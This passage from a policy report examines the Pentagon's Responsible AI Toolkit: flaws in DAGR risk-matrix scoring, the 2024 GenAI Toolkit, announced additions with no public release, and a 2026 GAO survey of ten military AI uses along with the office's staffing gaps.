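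Krisper sees arithmetic on ranks as the underlying mistake. Ranks of 1 to 4 put consequences in order, but they do not show that an extreme consequence is four times as bad as a minor one. The Department of Defense's acquisition guide similarly tells programmes to avoid fractional likelihood and consequence scores such as 2.4, because they imply more precision than the assessment has. DAGR's 2.1 and 4.3 are sums rather than single scores, but the objection applies to them too. DAGR's group sums also add risks together, which the international standard on risk assessment techniques warns that users of a matrix cannot do, since no number of low risks equals a medium one.

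*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) offers a reasonable defence of matrices. It tested Cox's argument on data about 12 infections that can spread through donated blood in Canada. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition Cox had warned about. The matrix still ranked the real medium risks above the real low ones, although its "low" category covered a thousandfold range. Wrong rankings appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections that fitted the trend. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

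*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in total, using hypothetical flood risks. Some matrices helped people understand the risks slightly better than text did, but changing the labels made a larger difference. When each step on the scale was five times the last, people who saw the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 scored 15.1 out of 24 on average, against 12.4 for those who saw 1 to 5. The participants were members of the public reading a finished matrix, so the result is weak evidence of how well experts fill one in. It suggests that a DAGR team should not label an extreme consequence "4" if it means something a hundred times worse than a minor one.

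The Department of Defense's description of DAGR partly answers the critique. It presents the questions as a guide to thinking about risk, not as go/no-go criteria or a route to an authority to operate. The Department of the Navy's *Risk Management Guide* (2026) similarly describes risk assessment as a qualitative process that includes the commander's judgment. If DAGR is used this way, a score of 12 is a good reason to discuss a risk early, and it matters little whether the score should have been 10. But the disclaimer covers DAGR's questions, not its thresholds. Scoring errors matter most at those thresholds, which determine whether a decision to field a system goes to someone more senior.

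A team can keep the matrix without adding up the scores. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, a framework published in 2025, includes a matrix that counts the scenarios at each level of severity and likelihood, and a log of the assumptions and uncertainties behind each scenario. This count would show seven extreme risks as seven extreme risks rather than as a total of 28. Where a team has real data on costs or delays, the acquisition guide recommends Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model thousands of times with varying inputs to estimate the combined effect of several risks. Few teams will have such data on a new AI system's failures, so a count with a written explanation is probably the better choice for those risks.

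## Later versions and evidence of use

The largest known addition to the toolkit is a separate version for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. The CDAO published version 1.0 of this GenAI Toolkit on 11 December 2024.

### The generative AI version

The department had already advised components, in its Guidelines and Guardrails memorandum, on how to deal with the risks of generative AI before they caused harm. The new GenAI Toolkit turns that advice into assessments and tools for project leaders, much as the original toolkit did for the AI Ethical Principles. Components still govern their own projects, and the CDAO offers them the toolkit as a technical resource.

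CDAO's launch notice, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), outlines the differences. The GenAI Toolkit keeps the original's structure and much of its content, and still guides a team through the product's life stage by stage. It has new or modified questions on the risks of generative AI and 33 additional tools; the original listed just over 70. It also has a prescreening guide to help users decide whether generative AI is the right technology for their need.

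Prescreening could save a team a lot of work. Suppose the drone team from the earlier example wants a language model to write a short report on each flight. If analysts only need the number of vehicles, the time and the place, ordinary software can put the detector's output into a template without any risk of making up a sentence. A language model makes more sense if analysts want to ask their own questions about the footage.

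The team would also need new gates, because a written report can mention every vehicle a detector would find and still be wrong about where one was heading. The team would have to check a sample of reports against the footage and set separate limits for omissions and false statements. It should also decide whether the limit on false statements applies to sentences or to whole reports. If 3% of sentences contain a false statement and errors are independent, about 26% of ten-sentence reports contain at least one.

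CDAO planned to merge the new material into the original web app "in the near future", but in September 2026 it still listed the two toolkits separately on its website. A team with a generative AI project should therefore consult both and record which one each answer came from.

### Which promised additions arrived

The CDAO announced many other additions in the original executive summary and in a February 2024 briefing by Johnson and Hanna, but the public record on them is incomplete.

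| Planned addition | Announced | Known outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI version | February 2024 | Published in December 2024 |
| Tailoring by type of project | February 2024 | Present in a later version of the web app |
| DAGR as a full defense risk framework, with NIST | 2023, for fiscal year 2024 | No known public release |
| Acquisition toolkit with standard contract language | 2023 | No known public release |
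| Red-teaming guidebook for human-machine teams | 2023 | No known public release |
| Version for autonomous weapon reviews | February 2024 | No known public release |
| Versions for classified networks | February 2024 | No known public release |

Some of these may exist inside the department, so the last column is weak evidence that nobody wrote them. But a team outside the CDAO can't base its plans on a document it has never seen. Fiscal year 2024 ended in September 2024, and for now it is sensible to assume that DAGR remains a guide whose users must set their own definitions and thresholds.

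The missing contract language probably matters most to buyers. The assessment lists subjects that a contract should cover, such as audit access and retraining, but a contracting officer still has to write the clauses. The red-teaming guidebook would have helped with failures that involve both a person and a system. If the drone team relied on analysts to catch the model's misses, it would need to know how often tired analysts skip a flagged image, which testing the model alone wouldn't show.

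For weapons, Johnson and Hanna planned "mock reviews" to refine the paperwork for Directive 3000.09, and wanted to combine that paperwork with other required documents in one template. A programme manager could run a small mock review without waiting for the CDAO by asking colleagues from another project to play the senior officials and say what further evidence they would want.

### Status in 2026

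In February 2026, 27 months after the public release, the CDAO still described the toolkit as a minimum viable product, a first release with just enough features to be useful. CSIAC's *The DoD’s Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), an August briefing hosted by a department information centre, had used the same label. The web tool had gained features in the meantime, so the label is a poor guide to how much the CDAO had changed the tool, though it does mean users should expect gaps.

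The February 2026 page offered the toolkit in "IL2 and IL5 environments". These are impact levels, the department's security grades for cloud services:

- *Impact Level 2* covers information that the department has cleared for public release, and other unclassified information of low sensitivity.
- *Impact Level 5* covers more sensitive unclassified information, including controlled information that needs extra protection and data from unclassified national security systems.

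Neither level permits classified information, and secret material needs Impact Level 6. The drone team could use the IL2 version to practise on an invented project, but a real list of where its model fails would help an adversary and probably belongs at IL5 or above. Teams should ask their security officer before they enter their first Statement of Concern, because a list of weaknesses can be more sensitive than any single entry.

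The page also refers to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025. The CDAO appears to have kept its name, which its website and the GAO were using in autumn 2026. GAO reports that in August 2025 the department put the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. It had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, the official who had set the Responsible AI tenets and signed the Pathway.

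### Who has used the toolkit

Many people have recommended the toolkit, but there is no well-documented public case of a named project that completed the assessment and changed something as a result.

Most events on record are presentations. At the CDAO's November 2023 workshop, contractors practised on imaginary systems. In their 2024 briefing, Johnson and Hanna listed pilots across the department, other agencies and international partners as future work. They also reported a version of the toolkit for NATO, which CSIAC describes as co-developed. Adapting the toolkit took real effort and shows interest from allies, but it does not show that anyone has used it to assess a system.

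Outside the department, a 2025 article in the trade magazine FedTech, *Building Responsible AI for Agencies*, credits the toolkit with "informing increased adoption of AI governmentwide". It cites a threefold rise in agencies' AI use cases in 2024, which could easily have happened without the toolkit. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, recommends the toolkit to developers as a structured way to assess risks.

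The best-documented practical experience is with the toolkit's predecessor, the DIU worksheets, which 11 vendors tried on real projects in 2022.

None of this shows that the toolkit is unused. Military projects publish little, and the web tool originally stored no answers that the CDAO could count. A bidder who claims experience with it may well be telling the truth, but the buyer should ask for a redacted export and an example of a decision that the assessment changed.

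### GAO's survey of ten AI uses

The GAO's October 2026 report is the best outside account of how military projects apply Responsible AI, though the toolkit is only a small part of that subject. A Senate committee requested the review in its report on the fiscal year 2025 defense authorization bill.

The GAO surveyed ten components between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one specific use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the GAO's report, the components were five military services (the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force), three agencies (the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency) and two commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command). The uses ranged from agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, to weapons.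 Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, mentions target recognition and counter-camouflage among them.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

| Subject | Yes or begun | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 | 0 |
| Oversight bodies set up, or begun, in guidance | 9 | 1 |
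| Steps to set up oversight activities | 7 | 3 |
| Office had identified operational risks | 6 | 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 | 3 did not know |

Four respondents also said that no requirements for their use case matched the Responsible AI tenets.

The components had made more progress on creating committees than on the work those committees should oversee. This is the more worrying part of the results, although some of the answers have innocent explanations. The tenets are broad priorities for the whole department, such as building a skilled workforce, and it is hard to say how they would translate into requirements for a target recognition system, so a project might require thorough testing and still answer "none".

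The four offices that had not identified operational risks are harder to excuse, because the toolkit asks for a risk assessment before anyone builds or buys a system. A very early project might not have reached that step, but an office that has chosen a use for AI can usually name at least one way it could go wrong. The three "don't know" answers on monitoring suggest that whoever answered had not seen a plan, though the systems may still be monitored. In a project with a named owner for each Statement of Concern, someone should be able to answer that question quickly.

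The GAO cautions that its results do not generalise to the rest of the department. CDAO officials counted 378 AI use cases in February 2026 and, according to EconoTimes, thought the real number was probably higher. The GAO did not draw its ten cases at random, and a large service such as the Army counts for no more in the results than a small agency. Even in a random sample, a finding of four in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

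The GAO survey also does not measure the toolkit's effect. It relied on what respondents reported about their own projects. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar projects that did and did not use the toolkit, and checking how the systems performed. The figures therefore can't show that the toolkit failed, or that the CDAO deserves credit for the seven cases with planned monitoring.

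Bot Mutiny reports that a Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. This is consistent with the CDAO's February 2026 page, which offered the toolkit only at two unclassified levels, two years after the office had announced plans for classified versions. A team on a classified network could copy the public questions into a local document, but would lose the filters and the links to tools. An Air Force respondent complained that industry partners' proprietary models revealed too little about their data or algorithms. The toolkit advises teams to settle documentation and audit access in the contract, but this doesn't help a team whose component has already signed one without those terms.

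### The council's pause and the vacant posts

The CDAO coordinates this work through the Responsible AI Working Council, which Hicks created in 2021. CDAO officials told the GAO that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed competing work, including a generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. The pause overlapped with most of the GAO's survey period, so components probably answered at a low point for coordination.

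During those months, officials from four components had run into problems that they thought collaboration would have helped with. According to Bot Mutiny, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work on the Pathway. The Air Force struggled to find out what others had done while it was building its own governance structure. The council has since resumed, but it still has no charter setting its roles or how often it meets, and the GAO warned that it could lapse again.

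Staffing is the larger constraint. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten Responsible AI posts in the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. As of February 2026 the office had filled three. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the same figure. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff during the restructuring that followed the August 2025 move. The CDAO's records for April 2026 listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort as unfinished, nearly four years after its publication. The toolkit was supposed to deliver the products of those efforts, so the vacancies and the toolkit's missing additions may well have the same cause.

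The GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter for the council and address the workforce needs of its Responsible AI Division. The department agreed to both by email. In late October 2026 both recommendations were still open, with no completion date. The charter should be easy to issue, since it mostly requires a few offices to agree on a short document. The office doesn't expect to hire anyone, so it is less clear what the department has agreed to do about workforce needs.

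The department's record on a related GAO recommendation is not encouraging. GAO had earlier asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed, and in August 2024 it sent GAO a plan to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish. As of September 2025, it had sent no further update. GAO now suggests that Congress consider directing the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the workforce.

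### A new meaning for Responsible AI

The January 2026 AI strategy may affect the toolkit more than the vacancies do. The Secretary of Defense issued it to speed up the use of AI on what GAO calls "a wartime footing". It calls for an "AI first" force across all components. By GAO's summary, Responsible AI now means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also makes a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it, and calls for metrics on how new AI affects the mission.

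The case for the change is that the law should set the limits on military AI, and a supplier should not be able to add its own. AI companies set rules for how customers may use their models, and such a rule could forbid something that the law allows and a commander needs. A military that depends on a model also has a practical reason to avoid terms that could cut off its access during an operation.

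But this definition covers what a supplier permits, while the five principles cover how the department builds, tests and controls its systems. The drone team's model could come with no usage restrictions and still miss 14% of vehicles in the desert. A component that treated the new definition as the whole of Responsible AI could meet it by signing the right contract. The GAO has a similar concern. It considers responsible development "critical" as the department speeds up, and gives the same reason as the Pathway, that confidence leads to faster adoption.

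The two definitions seem to coexist for now. A month after the strategy came out, the CDAO still presented the toolkit as a way to align projects with the ethical principles, and the principles were still on its website in September. However, EconoTimes reports that the strategy directs the CDAO to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with it, so the toolkit's questions could change. Teams that buy a model now should expect questions about the vendor's usage policy. They should record the answer next to their test results, since neither can replace the other.

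### Whether anyone tests such toolkits

The lack of evidence is common to toolkits of this kind. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of such tools. Most of the evaluations covered usability, such as whether people found a tool clear and convenient, and largely neglected whether the tool changed how developers built AI.

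Both of the CDAO's 2024 briefings list "empirical tracking of how RAI influences mission success" among the toolkit's priorities, but the CDAO has no known published results. Mission success would be hard to use as a measure because it depends on many things besides the AI, and a bad system may go years without encountering the conditions that would reveal its flaws.

A more practical test would check whether the toolkit helps teams foresee faults. Outside testers could examine finished systems without seeing the assessments, list the faults they find, and then count how many the teams had recorded in advance. If teams with the toolkit had recorded 30 of 50 faults and similar teams without it only 20 of 50, that would be some evidence in its favour. The test would need many projects, since one careless team could account for many missed faults. It would also be best to assign the toolkit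 at random, because careful teams are more likely to volunteer for it.

Three people could hardly run such a study alongside their other work. A smaller one would most likely come from the CDAO's Capabilities and Development Branch. Officials told GAO that the branch plans to gather lessons from Responsible AI tools and share them across the department.
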